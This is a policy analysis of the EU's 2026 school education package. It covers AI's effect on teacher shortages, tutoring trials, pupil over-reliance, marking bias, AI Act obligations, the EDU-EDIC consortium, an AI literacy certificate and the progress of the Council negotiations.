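The school still cannot fill two vacancies with the time AI saves. That time is scattered in half-hours, mostly in the evening, across teachers of every subject. To turn it into lessons, the head would have to give each teacher more classes, and each hour of teaching requires almost another hour of preparation, marking and meetings. A teacher who saves two hours can therefore teach about one more. If the vacancy is in physics and the school has three other physics teachers, it gains about three hours of physics a week, but the vacant post needs 20.

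| Time saved per teacher each week | Total for 40 teachers | Full-time posts on paper | Extra hours of physics from three physics teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes (English trial) | 17 hours | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 hours (31% of all planning) | 80 hours | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 5.9 hours (American survey) | 236 hours | 6.1 | 9.1 |

Even the time saving reported in the survey would cover less than half of the physics timetable. If a school used that time for extra lessons, its teachers would work as long as before, with more pupils to know and more parents to contact, so there would be little reason to expect fewer resignations.

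Letting teachers keep the time is more promising. Working two hours less for the same salary raises hourly pay by about 5%. As a rough guide to the effect, Sims and Benhenda found that 8% more pay led to 23% fewer departures in England. If all teachers valued free time as much as money and responded in the same proportion, saving two hours would cut departures by about 15%. A school where two of the 40 teachers resign each year would then keep one more teacher roughly every three years.

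These assumptions are optimistic. Much of teachers' stress comes from difficult pupils and parents, and making worksheets faster does little about either. New work can also take up the time saved. A head may ask for longer reports because they are now easy to write, or parents may use AI to send longer complaints.

### Tutoring pupils directly

AI tutoring could provide help that schools cannot staff. It would seldom reduce the number of teachers a school needs, because most pupils who need a tutor do not have one. If a school of 1,000 pupils matched the EU share among 15-year-olds, 34%, it would have 340 pupils who underachieve in mathematics. Tutoring them in pairs for three half-hours a week would take about 255 hours a week, or almost 13 full-time tutors teaching 20 hours each. Few schools could recruit that many, even with the money. If the pupils instead worked with an AI tutor in groups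 of 15, with one adult in the room, the school would need fewer than two posts.

An AI tutor would help with teacher shortages only if pupils used it, learned from it and could later do the mathematics on their own. Three randomised trials published in 2026 had very different results.

The most favourable evidence comes from Sierra Leone. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. This is more than pupils there typically gain in a year and equals the effects of online human tutoring in the Italian and Spanish trials. But Google was testing its own product, and European pupils start from a higher level and have more access to other help. The strongest pupils also gained the most, which is a drawback for a policy aimed at underachievers.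 Because teachers led the sessions, the result supports giving teachers an AI tool much more than replacing them.

The trial closest to European lower secondary conditions is *One Click Away* (2026), in which Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, an online programme of lessons and exercises. Pupils with access to its AI tutor seldom opened it, and their small gains were similar to those of pupils who used Khan Academy without it. Tennessee's schools differ from Europe's in language, curriculum and funding, but European schools are likely to have much the same problem with 13-year-olds who don't ask for help. Human tutoring avoids some of this problem because the tutor turns up and starts the conversation.

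*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations at an American university. The study covered classes taught by 30 instructors and compared classes taking the same course. The figure does not carry over to European schools, because university students work with less supervision than schoolchildren and a course grade may include much besides a test. But the result shows that an AI tutor can do harm beyond wasting money.

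*AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, also reports a small trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message that Google's model drafted and approved 76% with little or no change. Pupils who had received this help solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had chatted with a human tutor alone. The results are encouraging about quality, but a human tutor still had to be present, and the company behind the model again co-wrote the study.

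Overall, the trials favour AI tutoring in supervised, timetabled sessions. They give little support for buying licences and leaving pupils to use the software at home. A European ministry could test this approach at a lower cost than usual because the software is the same in every school. It would need to randomise which schools start first and later test pupils without access to AI.

### Pupils' own use and the risk of over-reliance

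Many pupils already use AI without a school programme. Four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited in the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). Use varies considerably between countries.

In *Friend or foe?*, the European Commission concluded from experimental studies that AI's effect on learning depends on how pupils use it. Pupils who engage with an answer and add their own understanding tend to learn more, while those who copy it mechanically can learn less. AI can also improve pupils' work without improving their knowledge. The Commission found that tools built for education generally lead to better learning than general-purpose ones.

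A trial in a Turkish secondary school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), shows how this happens. Almost 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, or only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while pupils who had received hints did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

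The better tool removed the harm but did not improve exam results, even though pupils did much better during practice. A teacher who judged either tool by homework would have greatly overestimated how much pupils had learned. This risk is greater in a school with vacancies, because a temporary teacher who does not know the class is less likely to notice that a pupil's homework has improved much more than their understanding.

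The Commission added in *Friend or foe?* that PISA 2025 had "confirmed" that mechanical use goes with lower results and constructive use with higher ones. "Confirmed" is too strong, since pupils who use AI thoughtfully may already have been better learners. The finding agrees with the trials and, although it does not replace them, it adds evidence from a large number of ordinary pupils in European and other schools, whereas most experiments take place in a few schools that volunteered.

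To prevent over-reliance on AI, schools need exams and some classwork without it, as well as lessons in using it well. Such lessons are the usual response to this concern and are sensible, but a 14-year-old who knows that copying teaches nothing may still copy late at night.

### Lessons without a qualified teacher

The boldest use of AI would be to run lessons without a qualified teacher. None of the measures the Commission announced in November is designed for this, and ministers have spoken against it, saying in their May conclusions that teachers should remain at the heart of learning. After the meeting, Romania's education ministry said it supports AI for creativity, personalised learning and new teaching methods, but as a tool for teachers and "not a substitute for them", according to Bursa's *Romania supports the use of artificial intelligence in schools*.

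For AI to cover a lesson properly, pupils would have to keep working without a teacher who can interest them in the subject. An adult would still have to be there to keep order and keep them safe. Someone qualified would need to decide what the class should learn, notice when the software had misjudged a pupil, and answer to parents for the results. The school would therefore still need a supervisor for every hour and part of a teacher's time.

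In 2024 David Game College, a private school in London, opened a course without conventional subject teachers for about 20 teenagers preparing for the national exams at 16. They learned from AI-based software with help from three adult coaches. That is about one adult for every seven pupils, far more adults per pupil than in an ordinary state school. Fees were about £27,000 a year. The course may suit the pupils who choose it, but it provides no evidence that AI lets a poor district manage with fewer staff.

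AI could more realistically help adults who teach outside their expertise. In a school without enough physics teachers, for example, a biology teacher might take some of the physics lessons. Before each lesson, AI could explain the topic to her, suggest an experiment and warn her about common pupil mistakes. She would need to know enough science to catch the AI's errors, and a biology teacher is more likely to do so than a supervisor with no scientific training.

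*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some trial evidence for this kind of support. The trial involved 900 online tutors and 1,800 American pupils. A randomly chosen group of tutors received AI suggestions on how to respond while they taught mathematics. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the pupils of lower-rated tutors gained 9 points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. Tutoring one child online is much easier than teaching 28 in a room, so the gain in school lessons could be smaller. Still, the larger gain with lower-rated tutors is relevant to shortages, which put less experienced people in front of classes.

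This would reduce the harm a vacancy does without filling it, and could make the vacancy easier to ignore. Ministries should therefore keep counting lessons taught by people without the right qualification, however good the software they use.

### Marking errors, surveillance and pressure to cut posts

Marking takes teachers several hours a week, so automating it is tempting, but a mistake can affect a pupil for years. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang of the American testing organisation ETS had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark 13,121 school essays. On a six-point scale, its marks were on average 0.9 points lower than those of human markers, and 1.1 points lower for pupils of Asian or Pacific Islander background. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers gave it no examples of marked essays. Newer systems may do much better,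 but overall accuracy can hide differences between groups of pupils, so a school authority should compare results by group before buying a system.

Human markers are inconsistent too, and defenders of AI marking can fairly point out that tired teachers are not a reliable standard. But one teacher's habits affect a few classes, while a fault in a widely used system skews marks in the same direction at every school that has bought it. Checking all the system's marks would take most of the time it saves. A reasonable compromise is to let AI suggest comments on practice work, where errors do little harm, and have teachers set the grades that count.

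Surveillance is a concern for both pupils and staff. Software that records each answer, pause and deleted sentence can show a teacher which pupils are stuck. An employer can use the same records to see when a teacher logs in, how fast she marks and how her classes compare with her colleagues'. This monitoring could well add to the stress that AI was supposed to relieve. Useful safeguards include collecting less data, deleting it early and agreeing in advance that managers will not use it to judge staff.

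ETUCE (2026) told its member unions in an AI handbook published on 26 November that AI must support education workers and must not be used to justify staff cuts. Governments with many vacancies can truthfully answer that they are trying to hire teachers, not dismiss them, but they can also cut staffing without dismissing anyone. A ministry under pressure to save money could abolish a post that has been empty for a year on the grounds that AI "covers" the work, and the shortage would then disappear from the vacancy figures. It could also raise teaching hours, arguing that planning now takes less time.

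In late 2025, teachers at the Valley Leadership Academy in Lancashire, England, went on strike because the school had engaged a qualified human teacher to teach mathematics by video link from hundreds of miles away. The school said it had done so because recruiting was difficult, but staff feared that the arrangement would become normal. An AI tool introduced in the same way would probably meet at least as much resistance, so employers would do well to agree class sizes and teaching hours with unions before buying one.

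### What the AI Act requires of schools

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, is binding, unlike the Council Recommendations in the package. It classifies AI systems by the risk their use poses. A system that helps a teacher write a worksheet is subject to few requirements, while one that helps decide a child's school or grade can count as high-risk.

| Use in a school | Treatment under the AI Act |
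|---|---|
| Inferring pupils' or teachers' emotions | Banned since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Deciding who gets a place, or which school a pupil attends | High-risk |
| Evaluating what pupils have learned, including to choose their next tasks | High-risk |
| Judging what level of education a pupil should receive | High-risk |
| Detecting cheating during tests | High-risk |
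| Monitoring and evaluating teachers' performance | High-risk |
| Drafting lesson plans and worksheets | Not high-risk |

Systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting scanned papers by class, are exempt unless they profile individuals. The third row therefore matters for AI tutors, because a tutor that tracks each pupil's weaknesses and picks exercises accordingly may well be high-risk, even if it never awards a grade.

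Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage their risks, use suitable data, document how they work and make human oversight possible. The school or authority that uses one must follow its instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the system's records for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess its likely effect on people's rights before they first use it. An employer must inform workers' representatives before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace. Any calculation of hours saved should include the staff time these duties take.

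These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has moved the start date for high-risk uses in education and employment to 2 December 2027, three months into the school year in which the Commission plans to pilot its AI literacy certificate. Systems on sale before the start date fall under the rules only if their makers change them significantly, but makers and users of those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

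The delay grew out of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The Commission presented it as a way to reduce administrative burdens, and the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. The ETUCE's *Stop the Rollback* (2025), a union statement issued the same day, called the wider package a major rollback of protections for workers' rights and public education. Both sides have a point. Rules protect few pupils if nobody knows how to follow them, but schools are buying systems now, and contracts signed in 2026 may last for years.

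Data protection law already applies. A school needs a legal basis to process pupils' data, and people have rights against solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A school authority could also write the AI Act's future requirements into its contracts now.

The Commission updated its ethical guidelines on AI and data in teaching in 2026 to cover generative AI and the AI Act. According to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*, the guidelines are non-binding and contain questions for teachers and school leaders on issues such as human oversight, privacy and fairness. The Commission acknowledges that AI can help with lesson planning, feedback and administration, but warns that general-purpose tools may lack the safeguards schools need.

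A head teacher could ask a supplier who checks the marks, what happens to the data, and whether a pupil can challenge the result. But a small primary school may not have anyone with the time to judge the answers. It would make more sense for a regional authority to examine each product once and share what it finds.

### Who decides how schools use AI

In May, education ministers agreed that teachers should help to design and evaluate AI tools. The Council noted that this was the first time EU education policy had addressed the relationship between AI and teaching. In its conclusions, it asks governments to train teachers, give schools fairer access to AI and consider how AI affects workload, assessment and administration. According to EPR's summary, AI should contribute to sustainable working conditions and put no extra pressure on teachers. Ministers were also concerned about bias, over-reliance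 and pupils' concentration.

A second set of conclusions followed on 19 November, two weeks after the package. The Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) states that people at all stages of life should be able to engage critically and responsibly with AI. Ministers want schools to use AI in an ethical, transparent and human-centred way that supports learning, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026).

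Council conclusions are political statements and, like Recommendations, do not bind governments. But a union can quote them to the minister who approved them. The request to consider workload is the most useful one to quote, because it gives staff a reason to ask for figures. Before a city renews a contract for an AI tool, staff could ask the city to show how many hours teachers spent on the task before and after it introduced the tool, including time spent correcting the output.

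At the European Parliament on 18 November, ETUCE director Jelmer Evers said that teachers must have a central role in how schools introduce and govern AI, and a part in governing EDU-EDIC (ETUCE, 2026). He also argued that individual teachers and unions cannot deal with AI alone. In its handbook, ETUCE asks for unions to be involved from the earliest stage and for a right to training and support.

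Unions, suppliers and finance ministries all have their own interests, and unions may resist tools that would help pupils in order to protect jobs. But teachers are usually the first to find out that a product doesn't work in a noisy class. Involving them early also helps the buyer, since pupils may not use a tool even when it is easy to reach. Pupils in Tennessee could open an AI tutor with one click and mostly didn't. A few weeks' trial in ordinary classes, with teachers free to recommend against the purchase, would cost a city much less than a licence nobody uses.

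## Shared digital services, the AI literacy certificate and screen use

Many European pupils hand in homework through Google or Microsoft software, and most of the AI tools they use also come from American companies. In its July plans for the package, the European Commission treated this dependence as one of three main problems in school education. Its response is EDU-EDIC, the consortium for shared digital services. The package also includes an AI literacy certificate for pupils and a pledge on screen use.

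### How schools become locked in

The Commission was concerned about schools' dependence on suppliers outside the EU for cloud hosting (storing data and running software on a supplier's computers), learning platforms and AI tools. It argued that this dependence limits schools' choices about teaching, ties them to other people's data standards and makes it harder to manage pupils' data responsibly.

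It also warned of vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would be too expensive or difficult, even if a better or cheaper product is available. Suppose a school has kept its worksheets, quizzes, marks and messages to parents on one company's platform for six years, and a rival offers the same service at half the price. The old quizzes may not open on the new platform, and teachers' comments on pupils' work may be lost. If each of the school's 70 teachers needs ten hours to learn the new system and rebuild materials, the switch takes 700 hours of staff time. The supplier can therefore raise its price quite a lot before the school leaves.

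Suppliers sometimes change their terms. Google gave schools and universities unlimited free storage for years, then announced in 2021 that it would limit each institution to 100 terabytes, shared among all its users. Institutions with larger archives had to delete files, pay for more storage or move files elsewhere.

Lock-in can also make data protection law harder to enforce. In July 2022 Denmark's data protection authority banned schools in the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and school software, because the municipality had not properly dealt with the risks to pupils' data. The new school year was about to start and the schools had no ready replacement. The authority suspended the ban in September to give the municipality time to fix the problems. By 2024 the dispute over what Google could do with pupils' data involved 53 municipalities.

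A European supplier can lock schools in just as firmly if its product does not let them export their data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud suppliers to help customers switch to another supplier, and from 12 January 2027 it bans charges for switching. But schools that switch will still have to retrain their teachers and rebuild their quizzes.

### Who founds, runs and pays for the consortium

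A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is a legal body for digital projects that are too large for one country. At least three member states write its statutes, agree on a host country and apply to the Commission, which can then establish the body by its own decision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1416* (2026) set up a consortium on cybersecurity skills on 30 June 2026, only about five months after five countries applied on 23 January.

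The Commission established EDU-EDIC on 3 November at the request of eight member states (Belgium, Croatia, Finland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain), The Brussels Times reported. The decision appeared in the EU's Official Journal the next day, according to InfoEUROPA's *Decisión Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas para la Educación* (2026). The consortium has its seat in The Hague and held its launch on 20 November. It already exists in law, while the two Council Recommendations still need ministers' approval.

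The founding member states have about 170 million inhabitants, almost two-fifths of the EU total. Germany, Italy and Poland are not among them, but member states can join an EDIC at any time on fair and reasonable terms.

An assembly of the members makes the main decisions, including the budget, and appoints a director to run the consortium. The Commission attends without a vote but can veto decisions about activities funded by EU programmes it manages itself. Companies and other organisations may also join if the statutes allow it, but member states must keep a majority of the votes. Schools are represented only through their governments. Teachers' unions have asked for a role in governing EDU-EDIC, but the general rules for EDICs do not guarantee one, so the founders would have to provide it.

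An EDIC can own buildings, servers and software, hire staff, sign contracts and go to court. The European Commission (2025) gave a similar consortium for shared open software legal personality and the widest legal capacity available in each member state. Of these powers, owning software matters most for schools. If EDU-EDIC owned the code of a reading program, it could let every school use the program free of charge, even if the company that wrote it went bankrupt.

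The members contribute money or support in kind, such as by lending staff, and EU programmes can add grants. The Commission's launch announcement, *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*, does not give a budget. The funding of two organisations that hope to become EDICs indicates the possible range. The Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026) puts the funding of an alliance for start-up policy at €8.5 million over its first four years. EBRAINS, a network that provides data and computing for brain research, relies mainly on two EU grants totalling €70 million.

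The founders of EDU-EDIC have roughly 23 million primary and secondary pupils. A budget of €8.5 million over four years would come to about nine cents per pupil a year. That budget could pay for a small office and technical standards work, but not for a learning platform.

### What EDU-EDIC will work on

The Commission has named four fields of work but no first product. The European Commission's *Member States join forces to develop sovereign digital infrastructure on education* describes them as follows:

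- shared digital infrastructure, with common technical standards and secure connections between countries;
- common rules and formats for exchanging education data;
- the development and wider use of European AI tools for teaching and learning;
- support for European education technology firms, most of which are small.

Data exchange is a sensible place to start because the other services depend on it. If a child moves from a school in Ghent to one in Lille, the new school may receive a printed report and have to type the details into its own system. With a common standard, the French school could request the record electronically, the Belgian school could check the request, and the details would arrive in the right fields. Someone would still have to interpret them, since a mark of 7 out of 10 in Flanders may not mean the same as 14 out of 20 in France.

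The plans for AI are vaguer. Judith Tielen, the Dutch minister for schools, cited AI-supported reviewing of schoolwork as an example of technology that develops faster than schools can keep up with. She wanted schools to be able to count on their systems being safe and available. The consortium could help ensure this by building its own tools or by testing and jointly buying commercial ones.

If the Commission builds shared digital services, "European" could mean several things. A tutoring program could run on servers in Finland but use a language model from an American company. That might protect pupils' data better, but the company could still raise its prices or withdraw the model. A ministry that doesn't want to depend on one supplier needs a program that works with several models, so that it can replace one without changing everything else.

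### How earlier consortia got going

The closest comparison is the Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), which collects language data and supports European AI models. France chairs it, and 17 member states had joined as full members by spring 2026. It takes part in several projects with funding from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, including OpenEuroLLM, which is developing open language models for many European languages. The consortium relies on EU project grants for much of its work, and EDU-EDIC may have to do the same.

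ALT-EDIC could also be useful to schools. Seven of EDU-EDIC's founders are full members of it, and Belgium is an observer. A company has little reason to build a history tutor in Slovenian, which has about two million speakers, but good public language data would make one cheaper to build.

The table shows how long the earlier consortia took to start work. It uses the Commission's progress report and, for the last row, Open Future's *Digital Commons EDIC announces leadership and initial projects* (2026).

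| Consortium | Set up | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language technologies | February 2024 | Fully operational, January 2025 | 11 months |
| Digital models of cities | February 2024 | Director appointed, November 2025 | 21 months |
| Blockchain services | May 2024 | Director in office, October 2025 | 17 months |
| Digital Commons (open software) | October 2025 | Director and first projects announced, March 2026 | 5 months |

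If EDU-EDIC took five to 21 months, it would reach a similar stage between April 2027 and August 2028, so a school choosing software for next September cannot wait for it.

Consortia can save time by starting with something that already works. The blockchain consortium had fully taken over an existing system from the Commission by March 2026. The Digital Commons consortium plans a shared set of office tools based on French and German government software. EDU-EDIC's founders could likewise share their best national tools with one another before ordering new ones.

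### The case for and against public tools

The Commission argues that sharing the cost avoids duplication and gives countries with fewer resources tools they could not afford alone. This is convincing for services that every school needs in much the same form, such as secure log-in, where eight ministries do not each need their own system. A public owner can also keep supporting a tool for deaf pupils or for a language with few speakers when sales would not cover the cost.

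A publicly owned service can still fail, however. When French schools returned to remote teaching on 6 April 2021, many pupils could not log in to the national distance-learning service because it could not handle the demand. Large American suppliers have much more spare capacity, and a public alternative would have to pay for enough to handle peak demand, such as on a Monday morning in September.

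Projects that share pupil data can also lose the public's trust. In the United States, inBloom, a non-profit with about $100 million from private foundations, built a common system for storing and exchanging pupils' records. It announced its closure in 2014, little more than a year after its launch, because parents objected to the amount of data it could hold and states withdrew. EDU-EDIC will have to follow stricter European data protection law, but parents may well have the same worries. EDU-EDIC would be wise to exchange only the data each task requires and leave the records with schools.

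Governments can often get what they want by bargaining. In 2021 SIVON and SURF, two Dutch organisations that buy technology for schools and universities, persuaded Google to change how it handled pupils' and students' data. A single school could hardly have done this. Eight countries negotiating together would have even more power, and would not need to write any software.

EDU-EDIC is also supposed to help European education technology firms, but a free public program could take away their customers. The consortium should probably run standards, log-ins and data exchange itself, buy most teaching software jointly from companies, and build only what nobody sells. Its contracts should let schools leave with all their data in a format that other products can read.

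### What the AI literacy certificate would test

The Commission plans to pilot an AI Literacy Certificate for 15-year-olds from the school year 2027/28. Participation will have to be voluntary for member states, because the EU cannot tell them what to teach or examine. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reported that "successful" pupils would receive the certificate, which suggests an assessment that pupils can fail.

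AI literacy means the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and question AI systems. The certificate will build on the AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary education, which the EU and the OECD published in June 2026. The framework has four domains, which the May 2025 draft called engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI. The draft divided them into 22 competences. The tasks in the table are examples of what an examiner might set.

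| Domain, as named in the draft | What it covers | What a 15-year-old might do |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging with AI | Recognising AI and judging its output | Find two false claims in a chatbot's answer about vaccines and correct them from reliable sources |
| Creating with AI | Using AI to develop ideas or products | Improve a short film script with AI and explain which suggestions to reject |
| Managing AI | Deciding which tasks to give to AI | Plan a history project, choosing what to do without AI and why |
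| Designing AI | Understanding how people build and shape AI systems | Train a simple image sorter and explain why it fails on some pictures |

At the launch, Mînzatu said the certificate would help pupils understand how AI works, check its answers, spot manipulation and "know when to switch off", according to Naharnet. Most of these aims belong to the first domain, and the last belongs partly to the third. She did not mention designing AI, which would be the hardest part to teach in a school without a computing teacher.

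#### How an assessment could work

The cheapest option is a computer-marked multiple-choice test. It can show whether a pupil knows that chatbots invent facts, but not whether the pupil checks a chatbot's answer when rushing to finish homework. A questionnaire in which pupils rate their own skills would be even weaker evidence, because confident pupils are not necessarily competent.

Practical tasks on a computer are a better way to assess digital skills. In the 2023 round of ICILS, an international test that includes such tasks, 43% of the EU's eighth-grade pupils lacked basic digital skills. France already certifies pupils' digital skills through Pix, a public online platform with practical exercises, and in 2025 it introduced a short AI course on the platform that is compulsory for some secondary pupils. The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in PISA 2029. A European certificate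 could borrow from all three, although PISA is designed to compare countries and does not give pupils individual results.

A portfolio, in which pupils collect work and explain how they used AI, comes closest to how pupils actually use it. But pupils may ask AI to write the explanations, and portfolios take a long time to mark. The EU has roughly 4.5 million 15-year-olds. If each of them submitted a portfolio that took 20 minutes to mark, the marking would take 1.5 million hours, a year's work for almost 1,000 full-time teachers. A short supervised practical test, followed by a five-minute conversation with a sample of pupils, would take less time.

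Examiners will also have to update the tasks often. A few years ago, pupils could recognise many AI-generated photographs by their badly drawn hands, but this method is now almost useless. Tasks about checking a picture's source will stay useful for longer than tasks about spotting visual mistakes.

#### What the Commission still has to settle

EUbusiness reported that the Commission has yet to develop the learning outcomes for each age and the guidance on assessment. Without them, schools cannot know what to teach for the pilot. At the launch, the Commission also left open which countries will take part, who will mark the tests, what pupils need to pass and who will pay. If different countries set different pass marks, employers and colleges will not know what the certificate is worth.

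Education ministers gave the idea some support on 19 November. In their conclusions on AI skills, they encouraged governments to use existing EU frameworks when updating curricula and assessment, according to The Brussels Times. A country could follow this advice without offering the certificate, for example by teaching pupils to check AI answers in history and science lessons. That may be the better choice where the timetable is full.

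The certificate could motivate pupils and give teachers a clear goal. It could also reward pupils who have already learned about AI at home, so a high pass rate alone would be weak evidence of what schools had taught. The pilot should therefore test pupils before and after the lessons and compare them with similar classes that did not have the lessons.

### The planned Healthy Screens Pledge

The Commission has not yet proposed the European Healthy Screens Pledge. According to EUbusiness, the pledge is meant to offer families and schools shared advice and tools for staying safe online, managing screen time and making enough time for life offline. It would work only if those who signed it changed what they do, and the Commission has not yet said who would sign it or what they would promise.

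Young people in the EU spend an average of 4.5 hours on screens on school days and 6.1 hours a day at weekends, or almost 35 hours a week, according to a survey reported in The Brussels Times' *EU panel warns of shocking adolescent screen time habits, mental health risks*. Among adolescents, 14% reported more than ten hours a day.

An expert panel convened by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen later recommended no screens before age three and a common minimum age of 13 for social media, according to Politis' *EU Experts Back No Screens Before Age Three, Social Media from 13*. The pledge would be much milder than a legal age limit, but it could reach families and schools sooner.

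Studies of phone rules in schools suggest what a pledge might achieve. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) found that exam results improved, mostly among the weakest pupils, after schools in four English cities banned phones. A similar study in Sweden found no improvement. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools with strict and relaxed phone rules. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during the school day, but their total use and mental well-being were much the same. They apparently made up the time at home, so a useful pledge would have to cover home as well as school. Parents would probably find the pledge easier to keep if a whole class signed together, since a 12-year-old without a phone would then be less likely to feel left out.

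### Can schools teach AI while the EU limits screens?

The Commission wants more pupils to learn about AI and also seeks to restrict young teenagers' access to social media. Mînzatu denied that these aims conflict, saying that educational uses of AI have "nothing to do with the addictive algorithms of platforms".

She has a good case on time, since a weekly 45-minute AI lesson would add about 2% to the average young person's screen time, even if pupils spent all of it at a computer. They could do much of the work on paper, such as marking the errors in a printed chatbot answer. The public seems to accept the distinction too. In an earlier EU survey, a majority favoured limits on smartphones in schools, and an even larger share supported digital tools designed for learning, according to Digital Watch's *EU survey shows strong public backing for digital literacy in schools*.

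Mînzatu's distinction between AI and social media is less convincing. The algorithms that choose videos for a teenager are AI, so pupils need to study them to become AI-literate. Social media companies have also built chatbots into their apps, and some AI companions encourage long emotional conversations. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. Parliament thus grouped some AI products with the platforms that Mînzatu contrasted with AI.

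A tool's purpose and design are a better guide than whether it uses AI. A mathematics tutor that stops after 20 minutes and reports to the teacher is quite different from a chatbot that sends a notification at 11 p.m. to restart a conversation. Educational tools can also do harm, since pupils who rely on AI may produce better work without learning more. The pledge could ask schools to choose tools without advertising, endless feeds or messages designed to bring pupils back, and EDU-EDIC could check for these features before recommending a product.

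The certificate also comes too late. If the EU adopts the panel's minimum age of 13 for social media, pupils will be able to use social media for about two years before they are old enough for the certificate. Lessons on recommendation algorithms and chatbots would be more useful at 11 or 12.

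## How the proposals would take effect

The two proposed Recommendations are much further from taking effect than EDU-EDIC, which already exists. For example, if the final text on basic skills advises governments to offer tutoring to pupils who fall behind, national officials, ministers, parliaments, local authorities and head teachers could each weaken or drop that advice before any pupil receives tutoring.

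### Negotiations in the Council

A proposal on schools first goes to the Council's Education Committee, a working party of officials from the 27 governments. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency chairs the meetings, drafts compromises and decides how much time each text gets. A proposal can wait for months if that country has other priorities. Ireland holds the presidency until the end of 2026, followed by Lithuania and then Greece.

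Numerical targets are especially likely to be lowered at this stage. In 2023 the Commission proposed that at least 25% of higher education graduates should have spent part of their studies abroad by 2030, and ministers lowered the figure to 23%. They also cut the target for vocational learners from 15% to 12%. Officials can also weaken advice by adding "where appropriate".

The member states' ambassadors check the text before education ministers adopt it. A Recommendation on education needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can block it, but ministers usually look for a text that everyone can accept. The European Parliament has no vote. The Commission can revise or withdraw its proposal until ministers act.

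A Council Resolution, which sets out shared political aims, is easier to block because it needs consensus. The presidency circulated a first draft of the resolution on education priorities for 2026–2030 on 2 July 2025 (Council of the EU, *Ontwerpresolutie van de Raad betreffende de tweede cyclus van het strategisch kader*, 2025). In November the ambassadors approved two other education texts but not this one (Agence Europe, *Preparations for EYCS Council*). Hungary then blocked the resolution at the ministers' meeting because it opposed the target for student mobility (Agence Europe, *No consensus in EU Council to adopt revised strategic priorities*). The final version did not appear in the EU's Official Journal until July 2026.

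### The position in early December 2026

Ministers had discussed falling basic skills before the Commission presented its proposals. They held a policy debate on the subject on 11 May, according to a Dutch government report published by 1848.nl, a site that tracks Dutch parliamentary documents. The Dutch schools minister Tielen (2026) told her parliament in *Verslag informele Onderwijsraad 15-16 oktober 2026* that they discussed it again, along with the new PISA results, at an informal meeting in Dublin in October.

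Ministers held their first formal meeting after the launch on 19 November and adopted conclusions on AI skills and on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Their main debate was about critical thinking and human decisions in a changing digital environment, according to a Romanian education ministry statement in Agerpres' *Comunicat de presă* (2026). The Council does not appear to have set a date for adopting the two Recommendations, though earlier cases give a rough guide to the timing.

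| Council Recommendation | Commission proposal | Adoption | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | November 2025 | March 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Blended learning | August 2021 | November 2021 | 4 months |
| Pathways to School Success | June 2022 | November 2022 | 5 months |
| Learning mobility | November 2023 | May 2024 | 6 months |
| Digital education and skills (two texts) | April 2023 | November 2023 | 7 months |
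| Careers in higher education | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |

At this pace, ministers would adopt the school texts between late February and early July 2027. May is a reasonable guess, because education ministers usually meet then. A ministry could then include tutoring in its 2028 budget and start it that September. Pupils who take PISA in spring 2029 would have had about seven months of tutoring.

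According to Xinhua, the Commission said it would start implementing the package at its education and skills summit on 20 November. The summit is a conference and cannot commit governments. It could help start projects that the Commission runs or funds, but it could not put into effect two Recommendations that ministers had not adopted. It can also bring schools and employers together. SwissCore's *Industry and education unite at EU summit* reported that the opening speakers in 2025 were Mînzatu and a member of the Mercedes-Benz management board.

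### Political support and demands

Governments already agree with much of the Teachers Agenda. At an informal meeting in January 2026, ministers discussed giving teachers more trust, recognition and time, and giving beginners careful guidance, according to a report published by the Dutch parliament. This should make the Agenda easy to adopt, but adoption would not show that any government had changed its position.

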